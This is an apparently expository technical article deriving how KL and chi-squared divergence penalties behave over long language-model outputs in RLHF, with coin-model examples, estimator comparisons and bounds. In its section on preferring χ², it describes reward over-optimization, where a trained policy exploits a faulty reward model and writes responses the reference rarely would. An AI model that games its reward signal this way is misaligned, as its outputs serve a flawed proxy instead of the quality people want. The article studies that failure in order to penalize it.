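# Chi-squared divergence between sequence models and its multiplicative growth with output length

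## Sequence models, density ratios and the two divergences

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) and the chi-squared divergence (χ²) are standard measures of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Both are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Researchers who train language models use such measures to keep a model close to the one it started from. Almost all of them use KL, but some have proposed χ² as a stricter alternative. A language model writes its response piece by piece. KL adds up across the pieces while χ² compounds, so χ² can become much larger than KL as the response gets longer.

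The simplest example has two symbols, heads and tails, and every symbol in a string is independent of the ones before it. The first model gives each symbol probability 0.50, and the second gives heads 0.55 and tails 0.45. We call this pair the coin model. Over strings of 1,000 symbols, the KL divergence of the second model from the first is about 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the χ² divergence is about 21,000.

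### How a model assigns a probability to a whole response

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prefix, meaning the prompt and the tokens written so far. A random draw from those probabilities picks the next token, the token joins the prefix, and the step repeats. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole response is the product of the step probabilities:

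$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This is the chain rule of probability. It holds exactly and assumes no independence between tokens, since each factor may depend on everything to its left.

Real responses vary in length. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) handle this with an end-of-string symbol that the model generates like any other token. The product then includes the probability of stopping where the response stops. Only more copies of the symbol can follow it, each with probability one. Padding a short response to length $T$ therefore doesn't change its probability, so we can treat $T$ as fixed.

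The probabilities of whole responses are tiny. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In one task it wrote continuations of 24 tokens, and there are about $10^{113}$ possible continuations of that length. In the coin model, every string of 1,000 symbols has probability $2^{-1000}$, or roughly $10^{-301}$, under the even model. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a sequence can be astronomically small even though a model usually gives every token some probability above zero. Such a probability alone is little help in judging whether a response is normal or strange. It is more useful to compare it with the probability that another model gives to the same response.

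### The reference model and the penalized reward

The trained model, $\pi$, called the policy in reinforcement learning, is usually compared with a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy is penalized for departing from this reference. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is most often the model after instruction tuning (training on examples of good answers to requests), and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

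In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, a second model learns from their choices to score responses, and the policy then trains to write responses that score well. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to pick the best of four continuations and fitted a reward model $r(x, y)$ to the picks. The trouble is that the reward model is only an approximation. If the policy maximizes the learned reward alone, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns, it may exploit the reward model's errors. So the objective subtracts a penalty:

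$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ is the average over responses sampled from the trained model, $D$ is a divergence, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes drift. In training, the objective also averages over prompts.

Ziegler and colleagues used KL for $D$ and gave several reasons for including the penalty. It keeps some randomness in the policy's output and stops the policy from moving far outside the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy drift further, the reward went up and the samples became less natural.

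The objective is now used beyond that setting. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) train models on mathematics problems with the same form of penalty, replacing the learned reward model with a program that checks the final answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, KL to a reference model remains the penalty in most implementations as of 2026.

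### Density ratios and KL

Both divergences are averages of some function of a ratio. The token ratio compares the two models at a single position $t$, given the same prefix $h_t$ (the prompt and the tokens before that position):

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_t)}.$$

A value of 2 means that the trained model was twice as likely as the reference model to write that token there. Since the probability of a response is a product, the ratio for the whole response is a product too:

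$$L_T = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t .$$

This is the sequence ratio. It is defined as long as the reference model gives nonzero probability to everything the trained model can write. Papers differ on which model they put in the numerator, and the $r_t$ of Shah and colleagues is the reciprocal of the token ratio.

The average of $L_T$ over responses from the *reference* model is exactly one, however far the trained model has drifted. This is because weighting $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and summing over all responses leaves the sum of $\pi$, which is one.

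KL is the average logarithm of the sequence ratio over responses from the *trained* model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log L_T\big].$$

$\log L_T$ is negative for a response that the reference model was more likely to write, but its average over the trained model's own responses is never negative. This average is called the reverse KL in the reinforcement-learning literature, and it is large when the trained model often writes things that the reference model rarely would. Swapping the two models changes the value of both the KL and χ² divergences.

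### Three forms of χ²

The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, without the logarithm. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, list several equal ways of writing it, and three of them are useful here:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(L_T - 1)^2\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[L_T^2\big] - 1 \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[L_T\big] - 1 .$$

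The leftmost form is the mean squared deviation of the ratio from one, over responses from the reference model. The ratio has mean one under that model, so this is also its variance. Expanding the square gives $L_T^2 - 2L_T + 1$, and because $L_T$ has mean one, the average of this expression is the second moment minus one, which is the middle form. The right-hand form comes from writing $L_T^2$ as $L_T \cdot \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The factor $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ turns an average over the reference model's responses into an average over the trained model's, giving the mean ratio under the trained model minus one.

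The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio over responses from the reference model. It also equals the mean of that ratio over responses from the trained model, minus one, so it measures how much likelier, on average, the trained model was to write its own responses than the reference model was.

Some papers define the χ²-divergence with a factor of ½ in front. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) do so in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, so their coverage coefficient, the mean ratio $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, equals $1 + 2D$, where $D$ is the divergence with the ½. Without the ½, it equals $1 + \chi^2$. In their penalized objective, they penalize the mean ratio directly and remark that the change of scale and the constant shift do not matter there. This is true of the optimization once $\beta$ is tuned, but the same $\beta$ gives a penalty that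 differs by a factor of two between the conventions, so values of $\beta$ from different papers need a check before anyone compares them. Sason and Verdú leave out the ½, and from here on χ² means the form without it.

### Why anyone would prefer χ²

The case for χ² starts from reward over-optimization. As training goes on, the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses falls, because the policy has moved to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. KL averages only the logarithm of the ratio, so a response that the trained model is a thousand times more likely to write than the reference model enters the average as 6.9, and one that is a million times more likely enters as 13.8. χ² averages the ratio itself, so the same responses enter as a thousand and a million. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe the contrast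 in terms of the log-ratio, which KL penalizes linearly and χ² exponentially. The χ² penalty is therefore largest for responses that the reference model would hardly ever write, where there is least reason to trust the reward model. Huang and colleagues add that the size of χ² reflects how well a reward model's accuracy on the reference model's responses carries over to the trained model.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain bad response once in a billion tries, and a faulty reward model gives that response a score $r$ of 1 and every other response 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. At $\beta = 0.05$, the smallest nonzero value that Shah and colleagues tried in their main comparison, the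 multiplier for the bad response is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. After rescaling, the optimal policy writes the bad response about a third of the time.

Now put χ² in place of KL. If $q$ is the reference probability of the bad response and $p$ its new probability, the best policy maximizes

$$p - \beta \, \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)},$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $p \approx q\,(1 + 1/(2\beta))$. At $\beta = 0.05$ that is $11q$: the policy writes the bad response eleven times in a billion.

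The comparison slightly favors χ² because it uses the same $\beta$ for both penalties, which isn't required. A KL penalty with $\beta \approx 0.42$ also limits the factor to 11. But retuning $\beta$ cannot remove the difference in how the two factors grow with the size of the reward error. If the faulty score is 2 instead of 1, the KL factor rises from 11 to 121, and the χ² factor from 11 to 21.

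A penalty this strong would hold back a rare *good* response just as much, and Huang and colleagues raise the concern that χ² might make training too conservative. Their guarantees and the training experiments bear on whether it does.

### The coin model at one token

For a single symbol of the coin model, the token ratio is $0.55/0.50 = 1.1$ for heads and $0.45/0.50 = 0.9$ for tails. The KL divergence is

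$$0.55 \log 1.1 + 0.45 \log 0.9 = 0.0524 - 0.0474 = 0.0050 \text{ nats}.$$

All three forms of χ² give the same value, as they must:

| Form | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared deviation from one, under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $0.5 \times 0.1^2 + 0.5 \times (-0.1)^2$ | 0.0100 |
| Second moment minus one, under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $0.5 \times 1.21 + 0.5 \times 0.81 - 1$ | 0.0100 |
| Mean ratio minus one, under $\pi$ | $0.55 \times 1.1 + 0.45 \times 0.9 - 1$ | 0.0100 |

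χ² is about twice KL whenever $L$ stays near one. KL is also the average of $L \log L$ under the reference model, and for $L$ near one, $L \log L$ is close to $(L-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(L-1)^2$. The term $L - 1$ averages to zero, which leaves half of χ². Nishiyama and Sason (2020), in *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and $\chi^2$-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications*, state essentially the same result as a limit, in which the ratio of $\log(1+\chi^2)$ to KL tends to 2 as the two distributions approach each other. For small departures, the version of χ² with the ½ is therefore almost identical to KL. Here both round to 0.0050, so someone looking at one token at a time could easily conclude that the choice of divergence hardly matters.

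For a 1,000-token string, multiplying the per-token KL by 1,000 gives the correct total, 5.0 nats. Multiplying the per-token χ² of 0.01 by 1,000 gives 10, but the correct value is $1.01^{1000} - 1$, or about 21,000, because one plus χ² compounds from token to token.

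## Why KL divergence adds up over tokens

Multiplying the per-token figure by the number of tokens works for KL because the logarithm turns the product of token ratios into a sum:

$$\log L_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \rho_t .$$

KL is the average of this quantity over responses from the trained model. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms depend on one another, so we can average the term at each position separately.

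The term $\log \rho_t$ depends on the prefix $h_t$ and the token $y_t$, and on nothing later. Averaging over the later tokens leaves it unchanged, because their probabilities sum to one after any prefix. With the prefix fixed, the average over the token $y_t$ is

$$\sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h_t) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h_t)},$$

which is an ordinary KL divergence between two next-token distributions. Averaging over prefixes and adding up the positions gives the chain rule for KL:

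$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big].$$

This does not require independent tokens. Suppose the trained model gives heads a probability of 0.55 on the first coin, and does the same on the second coin only if the first came up heads. After tails, it matches the reference model. The first position contributes 0.0050 nats. The second contributes 0.0050 after heads and nothing after tails. Heads comes first 55 percent of the time, so the second position's expected contribution is 0.0028. The total is 0.0078 nats, and averaging $\log L_2$ over the four possible strings gives the same number.

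In the coin model, every prefix has the same token-level KL, so the total KL is 0.50 nats at 100 tokens, 5.0 at 1,000 and 50 at 10,000.

The chain rule averages token-level KL over prefixes, so the sequence KL can be small even when the models differ greatly after a rare prefix. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this with an example in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose two models agree everywhere except after one prefix, where the token-level KL is 1 nat. If that prefix occurs with probability $p$, the sequence KL is $p$, which can be arbitrarily small while the largest token-level KL stays at 1 nat.

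### The penalty as a reward for each token

Text generation fits the standard setting of reinforcement learning if the prefix is the state and the next token is the action. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, describe how open-source versions of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common training algorithm, assign rewards in this setting. Every token receives $-\beta \log \rho_t$, and the last token also receives the reward model's score for the whole response. Over the response, these add up to

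$$r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \rho_t = r(x,y) - \beta \log L_T .$$

The average of the right side is exactly the KL-penalized objective, so splitting the penalty over tokens involves no approximation.

The optimum splits in the same way. Let $V(h)$ be the best penalized reward still obtainable after prefix $h$, with $V$ equal to $r(x,y)$ once the response is complete. The penalties on tokens already in the prefix are the same whatever comes next, so they don't affect the choice. The best next-token distribution maximizes the average of $V(ha) - \beta \log(\pi(a \mid h)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h))$, where $ha$ is the prefix with token $a$ added. The solution is

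$$\pi^*(a \mid h) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{(V(ha) - V(h))/\beta}, \qquad V(h) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, e^{V(ha)/\beta}.$$

Multiplying these probabilities along a response cancels all the intermediate values of $V$ and leaves $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ divided by the constant $e^{V(x)/\beta}$. The sequence-level penalty gives the same optimum.

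A two-token example is small enough to check by hand. Under the reference model, the tokens are two fair coin flips. The reward is 1 for heads-heads and 0 for anything else, and $\beta = 0.5$. At the sequence level, heads-heads gets weight $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and the other three strings get weight 1 each, so the optimal probability of heads-heads is $7.39/10.39 = 0.711$.

Going token by token, start at the end. After a first heads, the second token has weight 7.39 for heads and 1 for tails, so heads has probability 0.881. The value of being there is $V = 0.5 \log\big((7.39 + 1)/2\big) = 0.717$. After a first tails there is nothing to gain, and $V = 0$. At the first token, heads therefore has weight $e^{0.717/0.5} = 4.19$ against 1 for tails, which gives a probability of 0.807. The product $0.807 \times 0.881$ is 0.711 again. (Under χ², the two routes lead to different policies.)

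### Credit for later penalties

In that example, heads on the first token leads to the reward with probability 0.881, but its value is only 0.717. The difference of 0.164 is $\beta$ times the KL that the second token adds. Choosing the first token correctly therefore requires accounting for the KL penalties on later tokens.

Policy-gradient training does this by raising or lowering the log-probability of each sampled token, with a weight that reflects what followed it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the KL part of the gradient as the average of

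$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \sum_{s=t}^{T} \log \rho_s \Big) \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid h_t).$$

The choice of $y_t$ cannot change the log-ratios from before position $t$, so their product with the gradient averages to zero and we can drop them. This removes almost half the terms and some of the noise.

Many implementations also leave out the later log-ratios. They compute a KL penalty at each sampled token, add it to the training loss and differentiate. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this local penalty ignores a token's effect on the prefixes that come after it. In the two-coin example, a local penalty credits the first token with the full 0.881 without penalizing it for the second token's KL. Training then converges to a heads-heads probability of 0.752 instead of 0.711, even if every token-level KL gradient is exact.

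Yao and colleagues added the missing sum to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt. On mathematics problems, in their main large-model setting, this raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. The policy also drifted less than with the usual local penalty. They had to add the sum after GRPO rescaled the rewards within each group, because subtracting the KL from the reward beforehand changes the group's mean and spread, and so changes the objective. The exact split above holds for objectives that are linear in the reward, which GRPO's is not.

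Although leaving out the effect on later prefixes biases the local penalty's gradient, it also makes the gradient considerably less noisy, according to Zucchet and Linderman (2026) in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*.

### Which model writes the prefixes

The chain rule also requires the prefixes to be sampled from the model in the divergence's first argument, which is the trained model for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ and the reference model for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$.

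Zucchet and Linderman make this point about distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. A reverse KL over whole responses requires text from the student, and a forward KL requires text from the teacher. An objective that adds up token-level divergences can use text from either model and any divergence between the next-token distributions. By varying these two choices separately, Zucchet and Linderman found that students trained on their own text end up with lower entropy, meaning less varied output, because of the reverse KL at each token, not the source of the text.

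With this freedom, the sum may no longer be a divergence between the two distributions over responses. In the earlier example with the dependent second coin, prefixes from the reference model would start with heads half the time, so the total would be 0.0075 nats, which is not the KL divergence between the two models.

### Exact token-level KL

A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so KL has to be estimated from samples. The simplest estimate is $\log L_T$ for a response sampled from the trained model, which is correct on average but noisy. For 1,000 tokens of the coin model, the estimate has mean 5.0 and standard deviation 3.2, and about 6 percent of strings give a negative value.

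The chain rule allows a better estimate. At each prefix in a sampled response, the two models give a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so a program can compute the token-level KL exactly. The sum of these values along the response is still right on average and is never negative. It varies only because the prefixes are sampled. In the coin model, the token-level KL doesn't depend on the prefix, so any single string gives 5.0.

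Amini and colleagues, who propose this estimator, point out that the extra sums do not change the order of the running time, because generating the text already requires a pass over the vocabulary at every step. They tested it on a version of GPT-2 that they had tuned to write positive movie reviews, whose KL from the original model was 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, their estimator had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.16 for the plain estimate.

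They also trained 18 models with each estimator, at values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. The estimator that uses exact token-level sums produced 76 percent of the models with the best trade-off between reward and KL.

Amini and colleagues also state a theorem that the sum of exact token-level KLs never has higher variance than $\log L_T$. This is true at each position but not always for the sum. Take two fair coins as the reference, and let the trained model write heads-heads, heads-tails and tails-heads with probability one third each. Every response it writes has $L = 4/3$, so the plain estimate always equals the true KL of 0.288 nats and has zero variance. The sum of exact token-level KLs also averages 0.288, but it is 0.057 after a first heads and 0.750 after a first tails. The variation in the log-ratios at the two positions cancels exactly here, which seems unlikely in a real language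 model, so I expect the exact sums to help in most cases.

### Single-sample estimators and their gradients

Most training code works with the sampled token alone. John Schulman's 2020 note *Approximating KL Divergence* popularized three estimates of this kind, usually known as k1, k2 and k3. For one token of the coin model they come out as follows, with the gradient taken with respect to the probability of heads:

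| Estimate | Formula | Heads | Tails | Average | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $\log \rho$ | 0.0953 | −0.1054 | 0.00501 | 0 |
| k2 | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2$ | 0.0045 | 0.0056 | 0.00500 | 0.2007 |
| k3 | $1/\rho - 1 + \log \rho$ | 0.0044 | 0.0058 | 0.00501 | 0.2020 |
| True KL | | | | 0.00501 | 0.2007 |

k1 is the plain log-ratio. k3 adds a term that averages to zero under the trained model and keeps every sample from going negative. k2 is slightly off on average.

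An estimator of KL can have the right value but the wrong gradient when used as a loss. KL depends on the trained model through both the log-ratio and the probabilities of sampling each token, and differentiating a sampled penalty accounts only for the log-ratio. Tang and Munos derive the resulting gradients, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the same results. The gradient of k1 averages zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. k2 has the right gradient even though its value is wrong. k3 has the right value, but its gradient is that of the KL with the two models swapped. The difference is small for the coin model, but at a heads probability of 0.9 the correct gradient is 2.2 and k3 gives 4.4.

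Putting the estimate in the reward gives only the part of the gradient that comes from the sampling probabilities. That is enough for k1, because the other part of its gradient averages to zero. Shah and colleagues compared k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss while training two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. Using k1 in the loss made several runs unstable, and using k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ they tried. Training was stable with k3 in the loss, which is the usual choice in GRPO.

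k1 in the reward was stable too, and it gave better models. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, the average relative gain over k3 in the loss was 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on college science questions outside the training task. For Llama the pattern reversed, with 16 percent on mathematics and 4 percent on science. The advantage of the unbiased gradient looks solid across these two models, but where it shows up most does not.

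k3 can also fail as a plain measurement when someone applies it to whole responses. In the movie-review test of Amini and colleagues, it averaged 6.28 instead of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The trouble came from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the tuned model rarely did. For these, $1/L_T$ is enormous. The variance of $1/L_T$ under the trained model is in fact the χ² divergence with the two models swapped.

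### KL as the only divergence with this chain rule

Csiszár (2008) notes in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* that the Rényi divergences, which include $\log(1 + \chi^2)$, add up over *independent* tokens just as KL does. The chain rule is a stronger requirement because it also covers dependent tokens.

Leinster (2017), in *A short characterization of relative entropy*, proves that this requirement leaves only KL, up to a constant factor. The theorem concerns functions $I(p \,\|\, r)$ of two finite distributions, where $r$ is positive wherever $p$ is. It has four conditions:

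- $I$ is measurable in its second argument, which is a very weak regularity condition.
- Relabeling the outcomes in both distributions leaves $I$ unchanged.
- $I(p \,\|\, p) = 0$ for every $p$.
- $I$ obeys the chain rule. If a first stage picks $i$ with probability $w_i$ or $\tilde w_i$, and a second stage draws from $p^i$ or $\tilde p^i$, then $I$ for the two stages together is $I(w \,\|\, \tilde w) + \sum_i w_i\, I(p^i \,\|\, \tilde p^i)$.

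For a language model, $i$ is the prefix and $p^i$ is the next-token distribution. The third condition is necessary because the cross-entropy $\sum_i p_i \log(1/r_i)$ satisfies the other three.

An earlier theorem by Hobson also assumed symmetry, the third condition and the chain rule, but it needed continuity in both arguments and a monotonicity condition. Kannappan and Ng used weaker assumptions. Their theorem, as Csiszár reports it, assumes that $r$ is strictly positive and that the divergence between two fair coins is zero. It requires the chain rule only for splitting one outcome into two, symmetry only for three outcomes, and measurability in each argument separately only for two outcomes.

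Baez and Fritz (2014), in *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy*, start from measurements instead. An observer measures a system and has a hypothesis about the system's state given each reading. Baez and Fritz assign a number from zero to infinity to each pair of measurement and hypothesis, and show that only constant multiples of KL satisfy four conditions. The numbers must add when one measurement follows another. The number must be zero when the hypothesis gives the correct distribution of states. When a coin toss decides between two measurements, the number must be the weighted average of the numbers for each. The number must also be lower semicontinuous, which means it can jump down in a limit but not up.

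Csiszár, following Claude Shannon, cautions that such axioms only make a measure plausible and that its real justification comes from its usefulness. For a training penalty, however, the axioms describe a practical need, because anyone who wants the same divergence for whole responses and single tokens, with an exact split over the policy's own prefixes, has to use KL.

χ² obeys a chain rule with different weights. Leinster gives it for a family of divergences that includes χ²: the weight on the second stage is $w_i^2/\tilde w_i$ instead of $w_i$. This is the probability of the prefix times its density ratio, so a prefix that the trained model is a thousand times likelier to write than the reference model counts a thousand times as much as it would under KL.

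## How one plus chi-squared multiplies with output length

The product rule for χ² starts from the formula $1 + \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_\pi[L_T]$. The sequence ratio $L_T$ is the product of the token ratios. If the tokens are independent under both models, the average of that product equals the product of the averages:

$$1 + \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_T] = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho_t] = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + c_t).$$

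Here $c_t$, the token-level χ², is the chi-squared divergence between the two next-token distributions at position $t$. Multiplying across positions requires independence, which KL did not need, because the average of a product of dependent factors generally does not equal the product of their averages.

With two tokens, the rule gives

$$\chi^2 = (1 + c_1)(1 + c_2) - 1 = c_1 + c_2 + c_1 c_2 .$$

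Adding up the token-level values leaves out the cross term $c_1 c_2$. For two symbols of the coin model, the cross term is only 0.0001 of the total $0.01 + 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.0201$. But a string of 1,000 symbols has 499,500 pairs, and their cross terms add up to about 50, while the single-symbol terms add up to only 10. Groups of three symbols add another 166. The totals keep rising up to groups of nine, which contribute about 2,660, and then fall. All the groups together come to about 21,000, of which the single-symbol terms are less than 0.05%.

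| Symbols | KL (nats) | χ² | $\log(1+\chi^2)$ | $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.010 | 0.00995 | 0.0050 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.7 | 0.995 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 21,000 | 9.95 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 50 | $1.6 \times 10^{43}$ | 99.5 | $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ |

For short strings, χ² is close to the sum of the per-symbol values. At 10 symbols it is 0.105, while the sum is 0.10. The difference becomes large at around $1/c_t$ symbols, which is 100 for the coin model, where $1 + \chi^2$ doubles about every 70 symbols. If the two models are closer together, χ² still grows exponentially, but it takes longer to become large. With a token-level χ² of 0.001, the total reaches 1.7 at 1,000 tokens instead of 100.

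### The Rényi divergence of order 2

Taking logarithms turns the product back into a sum:

$$\log(1 + \chi^2) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log(1 + c_t) \quad \text{for independent tokens.}$$

The left side is the Rényi divergence of order 2. It belongs to a family that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced, with one member for each order $\alpha$:

$$D_\alpha(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[L_T^{\alpha}\big].$$

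Setting $\alpha = 2$ gives $\log(1 + \chi^2)$, the logarithm of the second moment of $L_T$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula approaches KL. Van Erven and Harremoës prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) that the additivity over independent tokens that Csiszár notes holds at every order.

Each coin symbol adds 0.00995 nats to the order-2 divergence, which is the logarithm of one plus chi-squared, and 0.00501 nats to KL. Both therefore grow linearly with string length, and their ratio stays close to 2.

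### A lower bound from KL

van Erven and Harremoës also show that the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order goes up, so order 2 is at least as large as KL. A direct proof takes one line. The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm (Jensen's inequality):

$$\log(1 + \chi^2) = \log \mathbb{E}_\pi[L_T] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log L_T] = \mathrm{KL}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 1 + \chi^2 \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

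Nishiyama and Sason list this inequality among the known relations between the two divergences. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to show that the variance of the density ratio is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}} - 1$.

The proof does not require independent tokens, so $1 + \chi^2$ grows at least exponentially with output length whenever KL grows at a steady rate per token.

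The bound can be very loose. For 1,000 coin symbols it gives a χ² of at least 149, while the true value is 21,000. The gap comes from the spread of $\log L_T$. When $\log L_T$ is roughly normal, $\log(1 + \chi^2)$ exceeds KL by about half the variance of $\log L_T$. For 1,000 coin symbols that variance is 10.0, so the estimate of $\log(1 + \chi^2)$ is $5.0 + 5.0 = 10.0$, close to the exact 9.95.

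The bound lets us turn a published KL into a minimum for χ². The GPT-2 model that Amini and colleagues tuned to write positive movie reviews had a KL of 6.76 nats from the original model over whole responses. Since $e^{6.76}$ is about 860, its χ² was at least that large. (The figure is an average over prompts. The bound still holds for the averages, because the exponential is convex.)

Recent studies of reinforcement learning tend to compare models token by token, so applying the bound to their figures requires a response length. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) covers fine-tuning in general and reports a median KL of 0.40 bits per byte of text across 66 pairs of a fine-tuned model and its base model. At that rate, a response of 1,000 bytes, which is a paragraph or two, would have a KL of 400 bits, and $1 + \chi^2$ would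 be at least $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$. I would not apply this number to reinforcement learning, which seems to change far fewer tokens than other fine-tuning does. But even a hundredth of the rate gives 40 bits over 10,000 bytes, which would make $1 + \chi^2$ at least $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

### Rare tokens

The coin model spreads its difference evenly, with every ratio near one. A single rare token can have a much larger effect. Suppose the reference model gives some token a probability of $10^{-6}$ at one position, and the trained model gives it 0.01. The token ratio is 10,000. The token's contribution to $1 + c_t$, which is an average of the ratio under the trained model, is

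$$0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100,$$

while its contribution to KL is

$$0.01 \times \log 10{,}000 = 0.09 \text{ nats}.$$

If the trained model scales down the probabilities of all the other tokens proportionally, then at that position $1 + c_t \approx 101$ and the KL is 0.08 nats.

This factor of 101 multiplies 1 + χ² for the rest of the response. Adding one such position to a string of 1,000 coin symbols raises KL from 5.0 to 5.1 nats and χ² from 21,000 to 2.1 million. Ten such positions in an otherwise unchanged response give a KL of only 0.8 nats and a χ² of about $10^{20}$. The trained model picks the rare token at each of these positions only 1% of the time, so about 90% of its responses contain none of them.

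### Dependent tokens

In a real language model, the token-level χ² depends on the prefix. Suppose that at every prefix it lies between two numbers $a$ and $b$. This time it is easier to start from the second moment, $1 + \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[L_T^2]$. Once we fix the prefix before the last token, $L_{T-1}^2$ is a constant, and averaging $\rho_T^2$ over the last token gives $1 + c_T$. The last token therefore multiplies the second moment by something between $1 + a$ and $1 + b$. The same goes for the token before it, and so on back to the first:

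$$(1 + a)^T \;\le\; 1 + \chi^2 \;\le\; (1 + b)^T .$$

We can also use different limits at different positions. Take the earlier pair of coins in which the trained model favors heads on the second coin only if the first came up heads. The first position has a token-level χ² of 0.01. The second has 0.01 after heads and zero after tails. So $1 + \chi^2$ must lie between 1.01 and $1.01^2 = 1.0201$. The exact value is

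$$0.55 \times 1.1 \times 1.01 + 0.45 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 1.0161 .$$

This is slightly more than we would get by averaging the second factor over the trained model's prefixes, because the exact rule gives extra weight to prefixes the trained model favors.

The upper bound is an instance of what *Shifted Composition III* (2024) calls a composition rule for Rényi divergences. It serves the same purpose as the chain rule for KL, but uses the worst prefix instead of averaging over prefixes.

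The lower limit $(1 + a)^T$ is often useless for language models, because two models usually agree almost perfectly at many prefixes, which makes $a$ close to zero and the limit close to one. Multiplying the factors $1 + c_t$ along each response gives better limits. After any prefix, $\rho_t^2 / (1 + c_t)$ averages one under the reference model, so $L_T^2$ divided by the product of all the factors also averages one. Therefore $1 + \chi^2$ lies between the smallest and largest values of this product over all responses the trained model can write.

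If every response contains at least $k$ positions where the token-level χ² is $a$ or more, then $1 + \chi^2 \ge (1 + a)^k$, even if the models agree everywhere else. Whether χ² grows with length then depends on whether $k$ does.

### Selection among whole responses

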